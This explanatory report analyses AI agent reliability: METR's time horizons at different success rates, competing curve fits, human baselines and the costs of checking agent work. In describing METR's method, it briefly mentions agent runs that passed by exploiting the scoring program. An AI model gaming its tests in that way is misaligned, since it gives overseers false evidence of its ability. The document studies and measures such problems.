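The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy also depends on the scale. Robustness is already so close to its maximum that it can't add much to the overall reliability score. Between the least and the most accurate agent, accuracy rises from 17 to 80 percent, while reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.85. The gap looks smaller, though it remains, when both are measured by how far they fall short of perfect. The share of failed tasks falls by about three-quarters, and the shortfall in reliability falls by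 about half.

A more basic objection is that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only when accuracy is nearly perfect, and that current agents are far from it. Pass^5 can still vary widely at 50 or even 90 percent accuracy, which supports their reply. The possible range is narrow at 99 percent, as the objection implies, but pass^5 does not measure how serious the remaining failures are.

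In *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this is one way they could be wrong. They think agents working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy before the pattern of failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. They also point out that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve fast. If the current trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years, but they don't expect this because they think going from 99 to 99.9 percent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. The 191 tasks in their study are too few to settle the matter, since METR (2026) estimates that measuring even 99 percent reliability takes about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths.

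More consistency can also make an agent less useful. People who use an agent to brainstorm want different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several approaches may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that users leave out or reweight any metric that conflicts with their purpose. This means that no single reliability score can rank agents for everyone.

### How often people fail

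People are not perfectly dependable either, so it makes sense to compare an agent with the person who would otherwise do the work. Human accuracy varies greatly between benchmarks. It is typically above 90 percent on GAIA, whose tasks are meant to be simple for people. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, Epoch AI puts it at about 73 percent, even though the median task takes people less than two minutes.

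METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks to measure how long the tasks take. These testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. According to Epoch AI's account of METR's original paper, the testers succeeded on nearly all of the 4-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour tasks.

One reading is that a 50 percent success rate on such tasks is respectable. If skilled people also fail half the time under the same conditions, demanding 99 percent from an agent holds it to a standard that they don't meet. Unclear instructions in the tasks may also cause some of the failures, for people and agents alike.

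The other reading is that METR's testers did worse than people do at work. Some lacked the expertise for a particular task, and others gave up because they were bored or interrupted. The pay also encouraged them to guess quickly or abandon a task for one where they expected to earn more. An employee who has to deliver a working program can ask a colleague, test it again or stay another hour. Epoch AI leans toward this reading and concludes that the human failures don't undermine its argument that many real tasks require success rates of 95 percent or more.

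The second reading is stronger if the question is whether an agent could replace a competent employee. A human success rate of 50 percent is as ambiguous as an agent's. It could mean that each tester had an even chance of success, or that only half of them knew how to do the task. An employer would try to hire from the half that knew how. But the agent should then be judged with a good prompt and the tools it needs, since lacking either may be why it failed.

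Human failures also affect the time horizons themselves. For most tasks, METR measures the length of the task as the average time of only the successful human attempts. A hard task can therefore look shorter than it is, because people who gave up after three hours, for example, don't count. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises AI models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The trend barely changes, with the doubling time shifting by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR notes a bias in the opposite direction, since its testers come to each task without background knowledge and probably take longer than an expert who already knows the project.

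A fairer comparison would use people who regularly do the kind of work being tested, pay them for correct results and tell them to keep checking until they are confident. The agents would get the same instructions. Even then, researchers could not measure pass^5 for a person by repeating one task five times, because people remember their earlier attempts. They would have to use five similar tasks instead, and some of the variation in results would come from the tasks rather than the person.

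## Task lengths at 50, 80 and 99 percent success

METR's 50 and 80 percent time horizons, and any guess about 99 percent, all depend on a curve fitted to the same successes and failures.

### From attempts to a time horizon

METR first needs a length for each task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR got lengths for the 228 tasks behind its chart up to May 2026. METR's testers made about four attempts at a typical task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while an ordinary average would be 2.5. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, so it used a length supplied by an expert.

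These are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. The shortest take people about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

METR then sets up an agent, adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, and runs it six times on every test task, with limits on time and the amount of text. Staff look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring program and correct those runs' scores.

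The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from almost certain success on very short tasks to almost certain failure on very long ones. It is easiest to follow in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the length of the task, and METR fits h and β to each model's results. The odds of success are even when a task is h long, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope, β, determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success.

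The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same curve:

horizon at p = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

With a slope of 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, because 80 percent success means odds of 4 to 1. At 99 percent the odds are 99 to 1, so the horizon is 1/99 of the 50 percent horizon.

### Current figures

METR's latest figures, from November 20, 2026, include results on its new, longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The working week is presumably the task length at 50 percent success, the figure METR emphasizes. The result applies to work that a program can check. Newsroom America reported that models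 did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments.

METR's results on its earlier tasks show how far apart the 50 and 80 percent horizons can be. The first row below comes from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), the second from tdko, and the third from an analysis by Alexander Barry of METR. The last row repeats the Mythos figures from the May 2026 exchange.

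| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 3 hours | at most 19% |

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon grew twelvefold and the 80 percent horizon less than fivefold. Barry found that much of the gap between the two horizons for Opus 4.6 comes from the way METR fits the curve, so these figures are weaker evidence that dependable performance is falling behind than they first appear.

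Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved its results, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. This happened because a steep logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks. If a model fails a few anyway, the fitted curve has to be shallower, which raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent horizon. With the altered results, the 50 and 80 percent horizons would have grown about ninefold and eightfold since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

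### Is the 80 percent figure a separate measurement?

METR says it uses the 50 percent horizon because it can measure that one best, the 80 percent horizon shows a similar trend, and METR has too few tasks to measure 99 percent.

The first reason is sound, and some algebra shows how much difference it makes. Suppose an agent makes n independent attempts at tasks of about the same length and succeeds at a rate p. The typical error in the measured success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by the steepness of the curve at that point, which is β × p(1 − p), converts it into an error in the logarithm of task length:

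error = 1 / (β × √(n × p(1 − p)))

The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50 percent success, 0.16 at 80 percent and 0.0099 at 99 percent. To locate the 80 percent horizon as precisely as the 50 percent one, METR would need about 1.6 times as many attempts, and for the 99 percent horizon, 25 times as many.

The second reason is weaker. Ord notes that in METR's original paper the 50 percent horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80 percent horizon every 213. But Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, concedes in a later note for METR that the 80 percent figure is not a fully independent estimate. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and the bottom separately. A model that improves at tasks it completes only 20 percent of the time can even end up with a shorter 80 percent horizon. Kwa describes the figure as something of an afterthought, which METR included as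 a check on the main result.

Barry's comparison of different curves weakens the argument further. He fitted each curve with some tasks left out, then checked how well it predicted the results on those tasks. The version that gave every model the same slope predicted them best. With a shared slope, the 80 percent horizon is always the same fraction of the 50 percent horizon, so the two trends match by construction.

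The match between the two trends in the original paper is still some evidence, because METR let the slope vary from model to model. If newer models had got much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones, their slopes should have become steadily shallower and the two trends should have separated. But the evidence about the easy end of the curve is indirect, and it hardly bears on 99 percent success.

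### Why 99 percent takes 300 tasks

Kwa's estimate of about 300 tasks for each band of task lengths follows from a rule of thumb in statistics. If an agent fails a fraction f of tasks, its chance of completing n tasks without a single failure is (1 − f)^n. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so:

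f ≈ 3 / n

A perfect score on 300 tasks is good evidence that an agent succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. A perfect score on only 14 tasks is equally good evidence of a success rate above 80 percent, and 5 tasks are enough for a rate above 50 percent.

Even 300 tasks is a bare minimum. An agent that fails 1 task in 200 fails half as often as the standard allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. To give such an agent a good chance of passing, METR would need to use more tasks and allow some failures.

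Running the same tasks more often is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent, about 60 percent of the sets of runs in METR's data would consist entirely of successes or entirely of failures. The real share is 83 percent. After an agent has succeeded at a task once, another success at it adds little new information, so 50 tasks with six runs each provide much less information than 300 different tasks. Kwa also wants the tasks to be highly varied, because a narrow set might leave out the type of task that the agent would fail at in real use.

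The tasks also have to be almost free of faults. If 2 percent of them have a wrong answer key or impossible instructions, a perfect agent will score 98 percent, and METR would estimate every model's 99 percent horizon as zero. This condition is hard to meet, since researchers found errors in almost half the airline tasks in τ-bench.

METR's 228 tasks range in length from one second to 30 hours. If the upper limit of each band were four times its lower limit, covering this range would take nine bands of 300 tasks each, or 2,700 tasks. METR would need only the bands around the 99 percent horizon if it knew roughly where that was.

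A different problem with the 50 percent horizon is that METR needs ever longer tasks to measure it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Tasks for measuring the 99 percent horizon would be far shorter and cheaper to time, but METR says very short tasks are harder to design and to get reliable human times for. Still, the cost of human time doesn't seem like a strong reason not to measure the 99 percent horizon.

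### Marcus and Davis's objection

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 essay, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised METR's tasks but called the measure arbitrary. Their example was METR's 4-minute time horizon for GPT-4. The time people need to count the words in a passage depends mostly on its length. They argued that someone could put together two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one with tasks that take people 30 seconds on average and the other with tasks that take 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 might get half of each right. They also asked where songwriting would go on the graph, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade.

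They concluded that nobody can use the graph to make meaningful predictions. It doesn't show which questions a model will answer or when it will learn to answer a particular one. They added that developers have probably produced a lot of extra training data for software, so progress in other fields might be quite different.

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, so a model whose measured horizon falls in that range could easily have received a different one. This happened to one version of GPT-4, whose horizon dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 when METR revised its set of tasks in early 2026.

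METR's staff agree that the number doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. Kwa reports that horizons in math are similar to those in software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. He also accepts a version of the point about training data. Developers can train models on any task that a program can score, so METR has difficulty building scorable tasks that don't overestimate performance in ordinary work.

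But Marcus and Davis went too far in dismissing the graph as a basis for prediction. On METR's software tasks, human time does predict how often AI systems succeed, and Nguyen and Fithian call the relationship strong. Extrapolating the graph also worked reasonably well. When Marcus and Davis wrote, the best model was OpenAI's o3, whose horizon they gave as 1.7 hours. METR then estimated that the best model's horizon doubled every 7 months, which implied just under 5 hours by February 2026. That month METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval whose lower end was 5.3 hours. The extrapolation was therefore too low, but it was much closer than the forecast of anyone who expected progress on these tasks to stall.

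### Three curves through the same results

METR has no measurement at 99 percent, so any figure has to come from extending a curve fitted to lower success rates. Researchers have tried three types of curve, which fit the results about equally well but differ greatly at the highest success rates.

The first is METR's logistic curve. Ord proposed the second in 2025 after asking why success falls with task length at all. He supposed that a task is a chain of steps and that failing any one of them ruins the whole attempt. If each minute of the task, in human time, carries the same risk, the hazard rate (the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far) is constant. Success then declines like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and the 50 percent horizon is the model's half-life:

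chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. The curve has only one adjustable number, and Ord found that it fitted roughly as well as METR's. It predicts an 80 percent horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50 percent horizon. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in METR's data was 0.25, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

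Hamilton (2026) thought a constant hazard rate implausible. People, for example, are more likely to die in infancy than in the years that follow. He therefore fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use when risk changes over time. It adds a number k to Ord's formula:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's curve. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises as a task goes on, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next moment. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model.

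For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours, the curves give quite different 99 percent horizons. On the logistic curve with a slope of 1, it is 10 hours divided by 99, or about 6 minutes. On Ord's curve, 2^(−t/h) equals 0.99 when t is 0.0145 times h, or about 9 minutes. The Weibull curve raises 0.0145 to the power 1/k. With k at 0.6, this gives 0.00086 times h, or about 30 seconds. The table adds a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, roughly the slope implied by METR's two figures for Opus 4.6.

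| Curve | Success on a 5-hour task | Success on a 100-hour task | 80 percent horizon | 99 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, slope 1 | 67% | 9% | 2 hours 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Constant hazard rate | 71% | 0.1% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 63% | 6% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 60% | 20% | 1 hour | 17 seconds |

The four are within 11 percentage points of each other on a 5-hour task, and telling them apart would take a lot of data. But their 99 percent horizons differ by a factor of 30.

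The slope matters at least as much as the type of curve. At 99 percent, the two logistic curves differ more from each other than the steeper one does from the Weibull curve. A logistic curve whose slope was chosen to also match the Weibull curve's 80 percent horizon would have a 99 percent horizon of a little over a minute, about twice the Weibull figure. A better measurement at 80 percent would therefore considerably narrow the range of 99 percent estimates, even without data at 99 percent.

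None of these curves allows for random slips on trivial tasks. Barry tried multiplying the logistic curve by 0.995, so that an agent fails at least 1 attempt in 200 however short the task is. In the example with a slope of 1, this halves the 99 percent horizon to 3 minutes. If the agent failed at least 1 attempt in 50, it would have no 99 percent horizon, because it would never reach 99 percent success on tasks of any length.

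### Ord's change of mind

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 4, 2026), Ord withdrew his hypothesis of a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because every model's Weibull curve had a k significantly below 1, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. The Weibull curve's better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because it includes his constant-rate curve as a special case and so can always fit at least as well. For a given 50 percent horizon, agents are therefore better than he had thought at tasks longer than the horizon and worse at shorter ones.

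Choosing between the Weibull and logistic curves is harder. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fit better for seven models and the logistic curve for seven others, with a slight advantage for the logistic curve overall. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it a more plausible description of how agents fail. He says it gives a 99 percent horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does, and he calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

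Hamilton's result also doesn't show that an agent makes fewer mistakes as it works. The data record only whether each attempt succeeded, so he had to infer the hazard rate by comparing short tasks with long ones. Ord had already pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look like a falling hazard rate. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90 percent chance of surviving each hour of an easy task and a 20 percent chance of surviving each hour of a hard one. It will complete 55 percent of the one-hour tasks and 42.5 percent of the two-hour tasks, the average of 81 and 4 percent. Those averages make it look as if the agent has a 55 percent chance of surviving the first hour and, if it does, a 77 percent chance of surviving the second, although its hourly risk is constant within every task.

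This probably accounts for at least part of the effect. GPT-5 always completed some of the tasks near its horizon and never completed others, so tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. To find out whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, researchers would have to record when each failed attempt first went wrong.

### What the human curve suggests

Hamilton also fitted the Weibull curve to METR's human testers and got a k of about 0.37. He puts the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, while Ord describes the models as clustered around 0.6. A lower k means that success falls off more slowly on long tasks. If both had a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours, people with a k of 0.37 would complete 20 percent of 100-hour tasks, while an agent with a k of 0.6 would complete 6 percent. On one-hour tasks, the people would complete 74 percent and the agent 84 percent.

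Hamilton suggests that people are better than agents at correcting their errors. Someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, whereas an agent keeps failing at random throughout. He found no link between k and model size. Larger models failed less often at every stage, but their hazard rates did not fall faster. If he is right, developers might need to train agents specifically to recover from mistakes, since making them more capable in general wouldn't close the gap with people.

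The evidence for this is thin. METR's testers differed in skill, and mixing people lowers k in the same way as mixing tasks. Some testers also gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. Hamilton warns that he was estimating two related numbers from limited data. Claude Opus 4.5 shows how noisy the estimates are. Ord expected its k to be closer to the human value, because its 50 percent horizon was excellent and its 80 percent horizon only average. Instead its k was similar to that of other models, and he says he is puzzled.

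Taken literally, a k of 0.37 would also mean that people who complete 10-hour tasks half the time have a 99 percent horizon of 0.4 seconds. Such an implausible figure is another reason to distrust any of these curves far from the data. It also suggests that some of the scatter in METR's results comes from the tasks and testing conditions, which would make agents' extrapolated 99 percent horizons too short as well.

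### How long dependable success takes to follow

If the slope or k stays about the same from model to model, a shorter horizon at a higher success rate means that models reach that rate later on tasks of a given length. Ord calculated in 2025 that, with a constant hazard rate and horizons doubling every 7 months, models would reach 80 percent success on tasks of any given length about 1 year after reaching 50 percent, and 99 percent about 4 years after reaching 50 percent.

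The delay at 80 percent has been slightly shorter so far. METR added Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its chart in April 2025, with a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. By February 2026, less than 11 months later, it had measured an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6.

With a doubling every 3.6 months, the delay at 99 percent would be just under 2 years on Ord's original curve, about 3 years on the Weibull curve and a little over 3 on the shallower logistic curve. These figures depend on the trend continuing and on the easy end of the curve improving as fast as the middle, which nobody has measured. Both sides can find support in the same curve. A 99 percent horizon hundreds of times shorter than the 50 percent horizon seems to confirm that agents are far from dependable on long tasks, but at the current rate of growth it corresponds to a delay of a few years.

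For GPT-6 Astra, a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80 percent horizon of between 4 and 13 hours, depending on which of the four curves is right. The 99 percent horizon could be from about 1 to 35 minutes. Naam cites a higher estimate, a reconstruction based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. It puts the 80 percent horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on September 1. That is at least twice what the 40-hour figure implies, so the extrapolations that Naam criticizes may have been too high even for METR's own tasks.

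### What the re-analyses leave standing

Two re-analyses from the autumn of 2026 tested METR's figures in different ways, and both support the trend more than the individual time horizons.

In October, Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They used item-response theory, the statistics behind standardized tests, to estimate the abilities of 26 AI systems and the difficulties of METR's 228 tasks together. They then related each task's difficulty to its human time with a spline, a curve that can bend to follow the data. The curve was close to METR's straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat.

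Equal steps on METR's chart therefore don't always represent equal progress. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new method predicted results on held-out tasks better than the old one, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. It moved some of those models' horizons outside METR's 95 percent confidence intervals but made almost no difference for the strongest models.

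Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities without converting them to human time. After rescaling, the points almost coincided with METR's chart. METR may therefore have been measuring general ability on its tasks fairly well, even where the conversion to minutes and hours was poor. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, which did not depend on any assumption about release dates.

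They warn that longer tasks may not follow the same line. The relationship between human time and difficulty could flatten again or become steeper beyond one day. This matters for METR's November figures, which depend on tasks that long. If week-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, horizons could grow from a day to a week with little real improvement.

In late November, ErnestScribbler examined the human times, which METR treats as exact although many come from a few attempts or an estimate. Including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14 percent. A consistent error in the times as large as the typical difference between testers would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

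METR's staff have found that other changes to the tasks and analysis shift the horizons by similar amounts. Barry estimated that correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon by 25 to 40 percent. When he left out the public tasks, roughly 15 percent of the total, the horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few research tasks on which the model had done very well. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR revised its tasks in early 2026.

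The trend is more reliable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time. It only shifts the date at which models reach a given task length. If horizons double every 3.6 months, even a factor of 2.3 moves that date by only a little over 4 months. The uncertainty about 99 percent is far more serious, because a factor of 30 between the curves is equivalent to about a year and a half of progress.

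The doubling time would change if the error grew with the length of the task. This is a real possibility, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler identified one possible bias of this kind that can't be ruled out from the published data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth in recent years would have been faster than the chart shows.

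The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's revision shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, but barely changed the estimate for the whole period since 2019. In a January 2026 note, Kwa extrapolated the long-run trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If the best models are now at 40 hours and the current rate holds, they will reach 167 hours by the middle of 2027.

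## When an unreliable system is worth paying for

Epoch AI argues that many real tasks require success rates of 95 percent or more. This is true of some tasks, but on others an agent that usually fails can still save money. Whether it does depends on what it costs to check the agent's work and what happens if an error gets through.

### The break-even rate

Suppose a company pays a person $400 to do a task. It could instead spend $10 running an agent and $40 having someone check the result, and pay the person only when the agent fails. If c is the cost of the run, v the cost of the check, H the cost of the human's work and p the agent's chance of success:

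expected cost = c + v + (1 − p)H

Trying the agent pays when this is less than H, which means:

p > (c + v) / H

In this example the break-even success rate is 50/400, or 12.5 percent. An agent that succeeds half the time lowers the expected cost to $250. The formula leaves out one-time costs, such as connecting the agent to the company's software. At a saving of $150 per task, a $30,000 installation would pay for itself after 200 tasks.

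*GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI study of professional work, applied the same formula to measured costs. An expert's work cost $361 per task on average, reviewing a model's version cost $86, and running the model cost less than a dollar. The break-even rate was therefore about 24 percent. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the expert's 12.5 percent of the time, so using it would have raised costs by about 11 percent. They preferred o4-mini's work 29 percent of the time and GPT-5's 39 percent, so using those models would have cut costs by about 6 percent and 15 percent, respectively.

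Those models are now old. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, a later benchmark based on GDPval, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, but its scores compare models with one another, so they don't provide a success rate for the formula. The original rates were also strict, because a task counted as a failure whenever the grader preferred the expert's version. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's failures, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar".

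### Removing the check

If nobody checks the work, errors reach whoever uses it. Let L be the cost of an unnoticed error. Leaving out human error for simplicity, the agent is cheaper than the person when c + (1 − p)L < H, or:

p > 1 − (H − c) / L

If an error costs $10,000, the agent has to succeed more than 96.1 percent of the time. If it costs $100,000, the agent has to succeed more than 99.6 percent of the time. METR mentions 98 percent for some critical tasks that are hard to check, which would be the threshold if an error cost $19,500.

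People make mistakes too, and counting those mistakes lowers the success rate the agent needs. If the person gets 3 percent of tasks wrong, the agent can fail 3 percentage points more often, so the required success rate when an error costs $100,000 falls from 99.6 to 96.6 percent.

An agent good enough to replace the person unchecked may still be worth checking. At 97 percent success and $10,000 per error, each task costs $400 with the person, $310 with the unchecked agent and $62 with the checked agent. The check costs $40, and each error it catches saves $9,600, because the company pays $400 to redo the task instead of losing $10,000. Checking therefore saves money as long as the error rate is above 40/9,600, or about 0.4 percent.

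By the rule of thumb behind METR's 300 tasks, the company would need about 720 correct results in a row to be confident that the error rate was that low. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a small Claude model that met a looser requirement by drafting 140 financial briefs without an error. Given the costs Lijo had assumed, a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts were wrong, and about 67 clean drafts were enough to rule out a rate that high.

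For the same $400 task, the required success rate can range from 12.5 to 99.6 percent, depending on the costs of checking and of errors, so there is no single rate at which AI becomes economically useful.

### When checking is slow or unreliable

Checking can cost almost as much as doing the work. If the check in the example cost $390, even a perfect agent would save nothing. Reviewing a model's output in GDPval took 27 percent of the time an expert needed to do the task. Lijo points out that this means GPT-5 can speed up the work by at most 3.6 times if someone reviews every output, however good the outputs are. OpenAI had announced that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the time the model takes.

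*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this problem will grow. More computing power makes it cheaper to produce work, but checking depends on scarce experts, and it takes longer to find out whether a longer task went well. For some tasks, checking may be possible but not worth the money. This is a theoretical argument, and it could be too pessimistic if agents also make their work easier to check, for example by linking each figure to its source.

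Checks also miss errors. If a check catches a share s of them, the expected cost becomes:

c + v + (1 − p)(sH + (1 − s)L)

The table gives the break-even success rates for the $400 task.

| Check | Error costs $10,000 | Error costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Catches 99 percent | 29.4% | 74.9% |
| Catches 90 percent | 74.3% | 96.6% |
| No check | 96.1% | 99.6% |

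A check that misses one error in ten is therefore of limited help when errors are very expensive. Such checks are common. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concerns pull requests (PRs), which are proposed code changes. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 contributions by AI agents and would have rejected about half of those that had passed the automatic tests. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their code after feedback, as a human developer would, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on their ability. But a company that relied on the tests alone would have accepted a lot of code that the maintainers didn't want.

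Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that programmers often write tests to validate one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works. This mistake usually costs less, because the company pays H for unnecessary work rather than L for an unnoticed error.

### Trying again

If a checker is perfect and each attempt is independent, a company can keep running the agent until it succeeds. That takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost is (c + v)/p. At 50 percent success, the $400 task would cost $100 instead of $250. The break-even rate is still 12.5 percent, because retrying saves money only if a single attempt does. With repeated attempts in GDPval, an expert's work cost 1.63 times as much as GPT-5's, but GPT-4o's work cost almost twice as much as an expert's.

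When a test is imperfect, more attempts also produce more wrong answers that pass. Suppose an agent is right 10 percent of the time, and a test accepts every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones will pass. About 69 percent of the accepted answers are right, and running the agent another 1,000 times won't raise that share.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, demonstrated this limit on simple programming problems. Programs that passed the tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. In many cases, no number of attempts would have let a weak model match a single attempt by a strong one. When the researchers subtracted points for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even with free computing, because passing programs were most likely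 to be wrong on the problems that took many attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a right one, the best number was sometimes zero. Proof checkers such as Lean avoid the problem of wrong answers passing the check.

Failures also tend to repeat. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyzes data in which one of Meta's older Llama models solved math problems 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96 percent of them. The estimated figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A Google model struggled with largely the same ones. Using several AI judges has a similar weakness. On another set of math problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

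Retrying can waste money when an agent keeps failing the same tasks. Suppose the agent in the example always completes half its tasks and never completes the other half. Trying each task once and giving the failures to a person costs $250 per task on average. Retrying the failures once first raises the average to $275, whereas it would lower it to $175 if failures were independent. Giving the tasks that the agent never completes straight to the person would lower the average to $225.

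### When people stop checking carefully

An agent that is usually right gives people little reason to stay alert. Lijo summarizes an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took about 38 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or they may have checked little because not much was at stake in an experiment.

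To separate these explanations, researchers would need to control what the checker believes. Lijo did this with an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs, each containing nine figures. When the true error rate was 30 percent and the reviewer was given that rate, no wrong figures got through. When Lijo gave it a false rate of 3 percent, it usually looked up nothing, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. The reviewer was acting on costs written into its prompt, so the result is only indirect evidence about people, but it shows how a reputation for reliability can cause errors.

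People may also skip checks even when they judge the agent's reliability correctly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who put in the effort of checking while their employer bears much of the cost of errors. Suppose an agent is wrong 5 percent of the time, and each error costs the employer $10,000 but the worker only $500, perhaps through a smaller bonus. Skipping the check costs the worker $25 on average. If checking takes $40 worth of effort, a rational worker skips it, although it would save the employer $480. In the model, a small change in a worker's skill at spotting errors can abruptly switch the worker between working by hand, delegating with checks and delegating without them. A better agent can also leave the employer worse off, because some workers then delegate too much.

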